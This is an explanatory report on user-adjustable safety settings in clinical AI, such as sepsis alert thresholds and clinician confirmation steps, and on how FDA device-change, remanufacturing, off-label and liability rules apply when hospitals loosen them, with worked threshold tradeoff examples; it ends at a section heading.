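# Adjustable safety settings in clinical AI and the rules for changing medical devices

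## What is a cleared medical device, and what is a safety setting?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help clinicians detect, predict or treat disease. Hospitals use it, for example, to find patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Many of these tools are legally medical devices, so a regulator reviews them before a company may sell them. Many also have safety settings, which are user-adjustable controls that limit the harm a tool can do. A hospital might raise the score that triggers an alert, or turn off the screen where doctors confirm orders. The regulator reviewed the tool with particular settings, so each adjustment raises the question of whether the hospital is still using the device that passed review.

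Two parties share control of such a tool. The manufacturer is the company that places it on the market and answers to the regulator for its design. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or clinician that uses it and may adjust its settings.

### What makes software a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a device if its purpose is to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Whether a product counts as a device therefore depends largely on its intended use, which is what the manufacturer says it is for, who should use it and on which patients. FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, defines intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling. Evidence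 of that intent includes their statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

Software can be a device for one use and not for another, even when the technique is the same. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's guidance on which software counts as a device, gives the example of software that analyzes images of the retina to control entry to a building. That software is not a device, but software that analyzes medical images for signs of disease is. FDA also applies the test separately to each function of a product. A product that stores, transfers and analyzes data has three functions, according to FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, so a hospital's record system can have one device function and many non-device functions.

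FDA considers software that detects sepsis from patient data and alerts a clinician to be a device function. The agency reasons that the alert is a specific diagnostic output, and that the urgency of the decision leaves the clinician too little time to check the basis for the alert. Some decision-support software for less urgent choices falls outside device law. When FDA authorized its first sepsis tool in 2024, the trade news site MedTech Dive noted that hospitals already used early-detection tools without FDA review.

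Labeling includes the indications, directions and warnings that users need to understand the intended use and stay within it. FDA (2024) set labeling rules for all sepsis software when it authorized that first tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis. The labeling must include a summary of the validation study and its patients, an explanation of how to interpret the output, and a list of situations in which the device may perform below expectations. It must also warn clinicians not to use the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. Such a warning cannot stop a clinician from doing so, which is one reason manufacturers build some limits into the software.

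### The three US routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice, while class II devices also need special controls (McNair and Price, *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Class III contains the highest-risk devices, including those that sustain life.

In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, called the predicate. If FDA agrees, it clears the device.

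A manufacturer whose device has no suitable predicate can request De Novo classification. If general or special controls can make the device acceptably safe and effective, FDA places it in class I or II. Later devices of the same type can then use it as their predicate.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The evidence FDA requires varies with the device, its conditions of use and its warnings.

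Most devices reach the market without premarket approval. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, FDA had let 95,147 devices onto the market through the 510(k) and De Novo routes, and 1,678 through premarket approval. The paper also reports about 1,000 devices with AI or machine learning.

A device authorized through De Novo can serve as the predicate for a later 510(k). In April 2026, FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device with the ImmunoScore, a De Novo device, as its predicate (FDA, 2026). The ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs to calculate a single risk score for a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Bayesian Health's software uses 115 inputs, monitors adult patients continuously whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and produces a single flag reading "Sepsis Risk High". FDA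 accepted that the two share an intended use and that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device can therefore differ considerably from its predicate and still be substantially equivalent, but the manufacturer has to describe the differences and support them with tests.

### What a reviewer examines

An FDA reviewer works mainly from documents. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends that manufacturers describe the software, including its users, patients, inputs, outputs and place in the clinical workflow. It also recommends that they identify the version they intend to release, explain any differences from the documentation, and supply a history of the versions they tested, along with test reports that show expected and observed results. If a software failure would pose a probable risk of death or serious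 injury, FDA recommends more detailed documentation, as it did for Bayesian Health's product.

The risk management file matters most for safety settings. The manufacturer uses it to list foreseeable hazards, including those from misuse, and the risk controls that reduce them. FDA ranks three kinds of risk control. Design features that remove the hazard come first, followed by protective measures such as alarms and automatic stops, and then safety information such as warnings and training. The manufacturer must then show that each control works and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a confirmation screen is one of the controls, the manufacturer makes that judgment assuming the screen is on.

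Bayesian Health's validation study covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The device flagged 79.4% of the encounters with sepsis within 24 hours of its onset, and raised no flag in 89.5% of those without it. The company's target was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% on both measures, but for sepsis encounters it was 74.2%. FDA still cleared the device based on its overall performance. The public summary does not break down these results by alert threshold, so it does not show how the device would perform at any other threshold.

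The reviewed range is the set of settings for which the regulator saw evidence of safety and performance. It needs its own name because the range on the settings screen may be wider. FDA recommends that manufacturers document all "ranges, limits, defaults, and specific values" that their software will accept, but software can accept a value that nobody has tested on patients.

FDA has proposed to look at settings more directly. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that a submission describe every element of the device that a user can configure. The recommendation is not in force. FDA still marked the document as a draft in July 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

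### The kinds of safety setting

Six kinds of setting cover most of what deployers adjust. The clinical examples below, including their numbers, are illustrations and do not describe particular products.

| Safety setting | What it controls | Clinical example | A loosened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The score above which a model raises an alert | A sepsis alert appears above a score of 60 out of 100 | The hospital raises the threshold to 80 |
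| Dose cap | The largest dose the tool will recommend or deliver | An insulin calculator recommends at most 15 units for a meal | The clinic raises the cap to 25 units |
| Patient-group restriction | The patients for whom the tool runs | A tool that detects strokes on brain scans runs only for adults | The hospital runs it for teenagers |
| Clinician confirmation step | Actions that need a person's agreement | Antibiotic orders wait until a doctor accepts them | The software places the orders directly |
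| Escalation rule | Who hears of an unanswered alert, and when | A low-glucose alert goes to the on-call doctor after 10 minutes | The ward extends the delay to 30 minutes |
| Guardrail | What a generative model may produce | A filter removes new drug advice from an AI-written discharge letter | The hospital turns the filter off |

A cap can be a hard limit or a soft limit. With a hard limit of 15 units, the calculator cannot recommend more than that. With a soft limit, the clinician sees a warning at 15 units and can override it. Changing a hard limit to a soft one therefore loosens the cap, even though the number stays the same.

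Whether raising or lowering an alert threshold loosens a safeguard depends on the harm at issue. Raising a sepsis threshold lets more sick patients go without an alert, while lowering it produces more false alarms and perhaps more unnecessary antibiotics. For a warning system whose main purpose is to catch a dangerous condition, loosening the safeguard naturally means raising the threshold.

A restriction on which patients a device is used for can be built into the software, written in the labeling, or both. Bayesian Health has not validated its device in children, patients on labor and maternity units, patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients who are not yet stable. An age filter in the software could exclude children automatically. If the restriction is only in the labeling, someone at the hospital has to read it and configure the tool to match.

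Guardrails are the newest of the six because they belong to generative models, which produce text or other open-ended output. FDA is still working out how to regulate devices built on such models. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked for comments on the devices' risks, their review before sale and their monitoring afterward (FDA, 2026).

### Who controls a setting

The manufacturer fixes some settings before releasing the software, such as a maximum dose hard-coded into it. Under the definition used here, this limit is a safeguard but not a safety setting, because the hospital deploying the software cannot change it.

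A hospital administrator controls other settings, usually during installation. The administrator might choose one alert threshold for the whole emergency department, or decide which wards run the tool. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA counts as users both the clinicians who read a device's output and the administrators and others who decide how to deploy it. An administrator's choice can affect thousands of patients, and a nurse who sees no alert may not know that the threshold has changed.

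Individual clinicians control the remaining settings. They can, for example, override a soft limit for one patient or silence an alert for an hour. These choices usually affect fewer people, and the clinician can see the patient. But clinicians make them often and under time pressure, so many small overrides can weaken a safeguard as much as one decision by an administrator.

### Why deployers loosen settings, and why regulators worry

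The most common complaint is alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore all of them. Even a device good enough for clearance can produce many false alarms. In Bayesian Health's study, the device generated 1,895 flags, of which 221, or 11.7%, were correct according to FDA's published summary. That is seven or eight false flags for each correct one. This count is strict, because a flag on a patient with sepsis is counted as false if it came outside the 24 hours surrounding onset. A nurse who has answered six false flags in a shift may still reasonably want a higher threshold.

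Hospitals also treat different patients, and this alone changes how often an alert is right. Let *s* be the share of sepsis cases that the tool flags, *c* the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, and *p* the share of all cases that have sepsis. The chance that a flagged case really has sepsis is then:

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

With Bayesian Health's figures of 79.4% for sensitivity (*s*) and 89.5% for specificity (*c*), and sepsis in 3% of encounters, about 19% of flagged encounters involve sepsis. This is higher than 11.7% because it counts each encounter once, however many flags it produced. The share rises to 46% if 10% of encounters involve sepsis and falls to 7% if 1% do. Two hospitals running the same software at the same threshold could therefore have very different proportions of false alarms.

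In practice *s* and *c* do not stay constant either. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that image-reading models can lose accuracy when the patients, the scanners or the typical course of a disease differ from those in the training data. It proposes that the manufacturer retrain the model. A hospital usually cannot do that, but it may be able to change a threshold the same afternoon. Locking every setting would therefore carry its own risk, because a threshold that worked well at the test hospitals may work poorly at another.

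Workflow is another motive for removing a confirmation step, because the step takes time and sepsis treatment is urgent. MedTech Dive describes a 2022 study in which patients with sepsis had lower in-hospital mortality when a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours. The study links survival to prompt attention from a clinician, so it does not support skipping slow confirmations and letting the software place orders. Clinicians may also have responded faster to patients whose condition was clearer or more treatable.

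Regulators worry that the evidence for a device may no longer apply once a setting is loosened. Carvalho and colleagues point out that device regulation traditionally assumes a product stays in its approved form. The test results and the risk file both describe that form. For sepsis software, FDA identified risks including delayed treatment after the algorithm places a patient in too low a risk category, and overreliance on the output. A higher threshold increases the risk of missed cases, and removing a confirmation step removes a check on overreliance. FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much, which grows stronger when people must act quickly. A separate test determines whether a given adjustment legally counts as changing the device.

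### An invented example: the sepsis alert

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sells hospitals a sepsis alert that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every hour. The manufacturer sets the alert threshold at 60. When a patient's score is above the threshold, the software alerts the care team and drafts orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. A clinician must confirm the orders before the software places them. The alert runs only for patients aged 18 or over.

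The FDA cleared this alert through a 510(k) submission. The manufacturer had tested it in adults, at thresholds from 50 to 70, with the confirmation step always on, and those conditions are its reviewed range. But the settings screen lets a hospital administrator enter any threshold from 0 to 100, switch off the confirmation step and lower the minimum age.

Suppose one hospital raises the threshold to 80 after complaints about false alarms. A second hospital turns off confirmation at night, when few doctors are on duty. A third lowers the minimum age to 12 so that its pediatric ward can use the alert. All three are now running the alert outside its reviewed range, even though none of them has changed the manufacturer's code.

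## When does changing a setting count as changing the device?

None of the three hospitals in the sepsis example would normally have to tell FDA what it had done. The reviewed range describes the evidence behind a device, but the duty to seek a new clearance depends mainly on whether the company that sells the device has changed it.

### The rule for cleared and approved devices

The main rule is 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a federal regulation on 510(k) submissions. It applies to anyone about to significantly change a device they already have "in commercial distribution." They must submit a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for example through a new design or material, or if it is a major change in intended use. They may not distribute the changed device until FDA clears it.

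The word "could" makes the rule broad enough to cover changes that the manufacturer does not expect to cause harm. The rule also covers improvements, so an update that helps a sepsis alert find many more cases needs a new clearance, as does one that makes it miss many more.

Devices with premarket approval follow a parallel rule, 21 CFR 814.39. The company that holds the approval must file a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, and for most such changes it must wait for FDA to approve the supplement. As written, this rule is stricter because it applies even if the effect is not significant. If a change affects neither safety nor effectiveness, the company can list it in a periodic report.

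Under both rules, the company is the first to judge whether a change is minor. If it decides that the change is minor, FDA may learn of it only when an inspector asks for the records.

### The decision steps for software

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives manufacturers a procedure for making that judgment. It is not binding and does not cover devices with premarket approval. FDA still listed the 2017 version as final in June 2026.

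The manufacturer first considers why it is making the change. If it intends to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, for instance in response to injuries, it will probably need a new 510(k) whatever the later answers are. Otherwise it works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer records its reasoning and stops.
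2. Does the change only return the software to the specifications of the most recently cleared device? A bug fix of this kind usually needs no submission either.
3. Does the change affect risks or risk controls? The manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k) if the change creates or alters a hazard that could cause serious injury or death, and the cleared device does not already control that hazard effectively. It probably also needs one if it has to add or modify a risk control to prevent such harm.
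4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, a new 510(k) is again likely.

Good test results do not change a "yes" to the third or fourth question into a "no". If the assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) even if the device passes all its routine tests.

The manufacturer compares each new version with the most recently cleared one, which may be several updates old. A company that raises its maximum alert threshold by two points in each of five updates therefore has to assess a ten-point change at the fifth. Without this rule, a manufacturer could change the reviewed device substantially through updates that are each too small to trigger a submission.

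Two of FDA's hypothetical examples distinguish loosening a safety limit from improving the software's calculations. Both involve a surgical robot that stops if its two sets of position sensors disagree by more than a fixed amount. The stops are often false alarms, and the surgeon has to press an override button to continue. In one example, the manufacturer reduces the false stops by letting the instrument tip travel further before the robot halts. The manufacturer's own analysis finds the new distance safe, but FDA would still require a new 510(k) because the change loosens a limit that the cleared device needed to prevent serious harm. In the other example, the manufacturer improves how the software calculates movement and keeps the original limit on travel. That change passes the risk-control question, and the manufacturer goes on to the fourth question. In both examples the manufacturer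 wants fewer false alarms, as does a hospital with alert fatigue.

In another example, a manufacturer changes the algorithm that an intensive care alarm uses to detect life-threatening heart rhythms. The change alters the alarm's sensitivity and specificity, and the manufacturer needs a new 510(k). Raising the threshold of a sepsis alert also alters its sensitivity and specificity.

FDA is less strict about a "snooze" button that lets users briefly silence a low-risk alarm on a dialysis machine. The button does not affect clinical function because the criteria that trigger the alarm stay the same. The manufacturer gives users a new way to weaken a safeguard, and FDA assesses the addition of the button. None of the examples involves a hospital changing an existing setting.

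### Why the duty normally stops at the manufacturer

The wording of the rules explains this gap. The duty to submit a 510(k) for a change falls on a person who distributes the device commercially. A related federal regulation, on the supporting data for such a submission, applies to a "person required to register" with FDA who intends to market the changed device. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert and runs it on its own wards does not usually fit either description. It is a user of the device, and changing the settings is part of using it.

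The hospital still has some duties under device law, such as reporting certain deaths and injuries that involve a device. But it does not have to ask FDA before choosing a threshold.

After the sale, the manufacturer remains responsible for the labeling, for investigating complaints and for every later version of the software. It also chose which settings to offer, and a device's design counts as evidence of its intended use. A control that lets hospitals lower the minimum age to 12 might therefore be evidence that the company intends the alert for children. However, under 21 CFR 801.4, FDA does not infer a new intended use solely because a company knows that clinicians use its device in an unapproved way.

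### Off-label use and the practice of medicine

Off-label use means using a legally marketed device in a way its clearance or approval does not cover. Running the hypothetical sepsis alert on 12-year-olds would be off-label, because FDA cleared it only for adults.

Congress protects much off-label use through 21 U.S.C. 396. Under that section, *Practice of medicine* (2024), device law does not limit a health care practitioner's authority to "prescribe or administer any legally marketed device" to a patient for any condition, as long as the practitioner is acting within a legitimate relationship with that patient. A doctor who sees a feverish 15-year-old and decides to consult the sepsis score fits this description well.

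A hospital-wide setting fits this protection less well. The administrator who raises the threshold to 80 may not be a practitioner and has no particular patient in mind. The protection also covers only a "legally marketed" device, so one could argue that a heavily altered device no longer qualifies. A hospital could reply that its medical staff chose the threshold together and that each doctor then relied on it in treating patients. The statute does not settle which description is right.

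The same section preserves FDA's power to enforce restrictions on sale, distribution or labeling that were part of a device's clearance or approval, or that FDA has set by regulation. It also leaves in place the ban on promoting unapproved uses. So a hospital may be free to try a threshold of 80, but the manufacturer could be in breach if its sales representative recommends that threshold as a remedy for alert fatigue.

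The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, applied the protection when it struck down an FDA ban on electrical stimulation devices. The ban covered only their use to treat aggressive or self-injurious behavior, and the court held that prohibiting a device for a particular purpose was regulating the practice of medicine. The chief judge dissented. Congress removed that obstacle in December 2022 by amending the law so that FDA can ban a device for particular uses. A ban is still an extreme measure, though, and FDA can regulate most loosened settings more easily through the manufacturer's labeling and design.

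### When an alteration makes someone a manufacturer

A hospital or contractor that alters a device enough can take on a manufacturer's duties. FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) defines remanufacturing as any act done to a finished device that significantly changes its performance specifications, safety specifications or intended use. FDA still listed this guidance as final in August 2026.

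Servicing, by contrast, returns a device to the original manufacturer's specifications. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) notes that FDA continues to hold off enforcement against independent companies that only service devices. Remanufacturers, however, must register with FDA, run a quality system, report injuries and obtain any marketing authorization the altered device needs. FDA classifies a company by what it does to the device, regardless of what the company calls itself.

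FDA's definition of safety specifications is broad enough to cover most safety settings. It includes the risk mitigations built into a device, such as alarms, sensors and fail-safe mechanisms. For hardware, the agency considers that removing, modifying or bypassing an alarm or interlock is probably remanufacturing.

For software, FDA replaces the hardware flowchart with a list of activities that are probably not remanufacturing, including installing the manufacturer's updates, reverting to an earlier configuration and managing user accounts. Most other software changes probably are remanufacturing. Adjusting a clinical setting is not on the list, but it is not remanufacturing unless it significantly changes the manufacturer's specifications. If those specifications allow any threshold from 0 to 100, setting it to 80 does not change them.

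In one of the software examples, someone adds a function that lets a customer service technician control a device remotely, including its settings. FDA calls this remanufacturing because remote control introduces new risks, such as an accidental reset. As with the snooze button, the significant change is the addition of a new control.

### Four cases for the sepsis alert

The four cases below use the invented sepsis alert, which has a reviewed range of 50 to 70 and confirmation always on. In the third case, the settings screen originally stopped at 70, and in the fourth, it originally had no switch for the confirmation step.

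| Case | What happens | Who must go back to FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Setting moved within the reviewed range | A hospital raises the threshold from 60 to 68 | Nobody |
| Setting offered but tested only at its default | A hospital uses a supplied switch to turn off the confirmation step | Not the hospital. The manufacturer probably must if its 510(k) left out the switch |
| Range widened after clearance | The manufacturer releases an update that allows thresholds up to 90 | The manufacturer, before it releases the update |
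| Safeguard removed in a way never offered | A hospital's programmers write a script that accepts every drafted order | Possibly the hospital, but the law is unsettled |

The first case is ordinary use. FDA saw evidence for a threshold of 68, and neither the software nor its labeling has changed. The hospital may still want to check how many cases it misses at 68, but that is a matter of good practice.

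The answer in the second case depends on whether the manufacturer's 510(k) described the switch. If it did, the switch is part of the device that FDA cleared, even though nobody tested the alert with confirmation off. The manufacturer has changed nothing since, so it has no change to submit. If the 510(k) left the switch out, the company has added a control that disables a safeguard to the device FDA cleared. The third question in FDA's procedure would then probably lead to a new 510(k).

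Intended use complicates the second case further. With confirmation off, the software orders antibiotics without a clinician's agreement, even though its labeling must warn clinicians not to rely on the output alone. A manufacturer that advertised automatic ordering would struggle to argue that the intended use was unchanged. A hospital that quietly turned confirmation off at night would be acting against the labeling, but no provision clearly requires it to file anything.

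The third case is the clearest. Missed sepsis can kill, and the upper limit of 70 was a risk control because it stopped hospitals from silencing too many alerts. Widening the range modifies that control, much as the robot's manufacturer modified one when it let the instrument travel further. It could also significantly reduce the alert's sensitivity in use. The manufacturer would probably need a new 510(k) unless FDA had authorized the change in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Installing the update does not make a hospital a remanufacturer.

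In the fourth case, the hospital bypasses a safeguard that the manufacturer gave it no way to turn off. The confirmation step is a risk mitigation, so removing it changes the safety specifications, and FDA's definition of a remanufacturer covers "any other act" that does so. On this reading, the hospital is a remanufacturer and needs FDA's authorization before it runs the script.

The hospital has three possible replies. It does not distribute the altered alert to anyone, and the 510(k) rule concerns devices in commercial distribution. Its script may also press the "accept" button without altering the manufacturer's code, so the hospital could deny having changed the device. FDA counts bypassing a hardware interlock as changing the device but does not discuss this point for software. The third reply is that 21 CFR 807.65(d) exempts from registration licensed practitioners who make or alter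 devices solely for use in their own practice. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, a law-firm analysis, presents the registration rule as FDA's way of carrying out the practice-of-medicine provision. A doctor in a solo practice could rely on the exemption with some confidence, but the words "licensed practitioner" fit a hospital company with thousands of employees less well.

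The hospital's position would weaken if it shared the script with other hospitals, and a contractor that sold the script would have almost no defense. In all of these cases, the original manufacturer would not have to file a new 510(k), because it did not make the change. But if the manufacturer learns that the altered alert may have contributed to a death, it may still have to investigate and report.

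### Ordinary use, or an unreviewed device?

Supporters of the ordinary-use view can point to devices that hospitals have adjusted for decades. Nurses change the rate on an infusion pump and the alarm limits on a heart monitor many times a day, and nobody thinks each change creates a new device. The settings are part of the design, and FDA can object to the documented range before the device goes on sale.

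There are also practical reasons for this view. A hospital can see sooner than the manufacturer or FDA that a threshold is producing too many false alarms. But it could not easily write a 510(k), even if the law required one, because it does not have the manufacturer's design records or test data. If every adjustment needed a submission, hospitals would keep settings they knew were wrong for their patients.

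The opposing view is that a patient's risk does not depend on who moved the threshold. Some hospitals can use the settings screen to change an alert's sensitivity by an amount that would require a new 510(k) if the manufacturer did it. The hospital doesn't have to file anything, and the alert keeps the same name, labeling and published accuracy figures. A nurse who looks up those figures will find results for an alert that behaves differently from the one on the ward.

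The comparison with infusion pumps also has a weakness. A nurse can watch how a patient responds to a new pump rate, but an administrator who raises a sepsis threshold can't watch how patients respond to it. And if choosing a supplied setting never counts as changing the device, a manufacturer has a reason to offer a very wide range and let customers choose values nobody has tested.

The ordinary-use view is the better reading of current law, because the rules apply to the device's seller and a supplied setting is part of what the seller provides. But the opposing view is right that clearance does not show how the alert performs at an untested setting, and the change rules don't require anyone to find out. FDA can therefore deal with the problem most effectively during the original review, when it can still ask why the settings screen goes up to 100 if the tests stopped at 70.

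Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that FDA cannot properly assess statistical models under device law, which suits physical objects. Kim reports that more than 1,200 AI devices have reached the market, 96% of them through the 510(k) route, which Kim describes as designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing. That description is too sweeping, since FDA reviewed a validation study before it cleared Bayesian Health's device. Kim suggests that FDA could regulate medical AI as drugs or create a new center for it. Neither step would necessarily bring a hospital's settings under review, because doctors may prescribe drugs off-label too.

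### Who is liable when a loosened setting harms a patient?

Injured patients usually sue under state law, so the first issue is whether federal device law blocks, or "preempts," the claim. Congress barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, by Sreekumar and Horton, traces how the Supreme Court has applied this bar to devices that reach the market by different routes.

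In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court gave manufacturers of 510(k) devices much less protection from state-law claims than those with premarket approval have, reasoning that a 510(k) shows that a device is similar to an older one but does not establish that it is safe. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) confirmed that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims, including general ones such as failure to warn. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, in which the state-law duty matches a federal duty the manufacturer violated.

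For a cleared sepsis alert, this means a patient could probably sue the manufacturer for defective design, for example because it supplied a way to turn off an important safeguard. The manufacturer might have a better defense against a claim that its warnings were inadequate. Sreekumar and Horton note that some courts have found preemption where FDA imposed special controls on a type of device, and FDA has set special controls for the labeling of sepsis software. If courts look at which features FDA considered, the manufacturer would have little basis for claiming preemption over an untested setting.

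How to divide blame among the manufacturer, the hospital and the doctor is much less settled. Sreekumar and Horton identify two open issues. The first is the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor should do with an AI tool's output. The second is the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. That doctrine depends on the doctor weighing the warning before using the product, so it fits poorly when an administrator chose the threshold and the doctor never learned of it.

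In many states, manufacturers can also argue that someone substantially altered the product after the sale. This defense looks strong against the hospital that wrote its own script, but weaker against one that used a supplied switch, since the manufacturer could foresee that someone would turn it off.

Contracts can shift the cost again. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, has proposed splitting responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The proposal also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes the principle as holding each party accountable for its own part. This would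 suit settings well, because the manufacturer chooses the range and the hospital chooses the value. However, the AMA's members have an interest in sharing liability, and courts do not have to follow its proposal.

### Gottlieb's proposal for models built in hospitals

Some hospitals build their own models, which makes them both manufacturer and deployer. They train the model, pick the threshold and treat the patients. There may be no cleared version to compare a later change with.

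Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed a separate framework for such models in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. He wants Congress to write specific rules for AI that academic medical centers (hospitals that also teach and do research) develop and use, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The proposal would regulate these models, but not as commercial medical devices. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan, though so few interviews are weak evidence of wider opinion.

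The proposal extends Gottlieb's 2025 argument, in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, that treating advanced analytical tools as devices could keep them out of electronic medical records, where they can combine many kinds of patient data. A separate framework could let a center adjust its own model without going through the commercial device process. The argument for this framework relies partly on the expertise of such centers, whereas an ordinary hospital that buys a sepsis alert may have nobody qualified to test a new threshold. The proposal concerns models that a center both develops and uses, so it would not change how the four cases above are treated.

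## What happens to performance when a safeguard is loosened?

Raising an alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Hospitals can calculate part of this tradeoff, and since 2021 several research groups have measured the rest in models that hospitals use.

### Measures that depend on the threshold

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick.

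Anyone who scores above 80 also scores above 60, so raising the threshold can't increase sensitivity or reduce specificity. It usually increases positive predictive value.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a tool's sensitivity against its false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The curve runs from a threshold so high that the tool flags nobody to one so low that it flags everybody. When a hospital picks a threshold, it picks a point on this curve.

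Manufacturers and researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC, because the AUC depends only on how patients' scores compare with each other. It therefore measures how well a model ranks patients, but not how many sick patients the model will miss at a given setting.

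One deployed model shows how much the AUC can leave out. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied a score that predicts cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care, using records from 48,790 admissions to a Korean hospital. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the model. The score's AUC was 0.895 for events six hours ahead.

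| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78.3% | 84.3% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| 29 | 58.5% | 95.3% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| 60 | 19.4% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

Each of these thresholds is best by some standard. A threshold of 15 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a rule known as Youden's index. A threshold of 60 gives the highest F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value. The researchers preferred 29 because it kept alarms between 3 and 10 per 100 patient-days, which they considered manageable. The higher thresholds gave staff less warning because a deteriorating patient takes longer to reach them.

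### A worked example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 10,000 patients, of whom 2%, or 200, have sepsis. It is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Sepsis cases detected | 180 | 150 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 980 | 294 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 33.8% |

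These results could easily come from the same model. Suppose the scores of patients with sepsis and of those without it each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread but different averages. This is the equal-variance binormal model. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

*d* = *z*(sensitivity) + *z*(specificity)

where *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance comes to 2.563 at the lower threshold and 2.555 at the higher one, so the two points lie on almost the same curve. The AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it is about 0.965 in both cases.

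Moving to the higher threshold adds 30 missed cases and removes 686 false alarms, or about 23 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. A hospital that considers a missed case more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm should keep the lower threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, uses the same reasoning to weight misses and false alarms by how bad each is, then finds the threshold that minimizes the weighted errors. The threshold for a given weighting can differ between models, so a hospital that replaces its model may need a new threshold even if its priorities stay the same.

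Alert fatigue is a better argument for the higher threshold than the ratio of 23, which may look too low given that sepsis can be fatal. The lower threshold produces 1,160 alerts and the higher one 444. If staff act on every alert at the higher threshold but on fewer than five in six at the lower one, more patients with sepsis will be treated at the higher threshold. This assumes that staff ignore correct and false alerts equally often, which a hospital would need to check.

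Hospitals can also start from the number of alerts they can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a proposal for an intensive care warning tool, suggests that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, or 120 scores in total. If the staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the tool can raise an alert on no more than 1.7% of scores.

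A reviewer who saw results only for the lower threshold would know one point on the curve. If higher scores always mean higher risk, that point limits the possible sensitivity at other thresholds, but only loosely. At a specificity of 0.97, sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 89%, so the alert could detect between 54 and 178 of the 200 cases. Knowing the AUC would narrow this range but not give an exact answer. The binormal model predicts a sensitivity of 75%, but real scores may not follow the model, especially at the extremes. The reviewer would also not know whether the 30 extra misses were mild cases or patients close to death.

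### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

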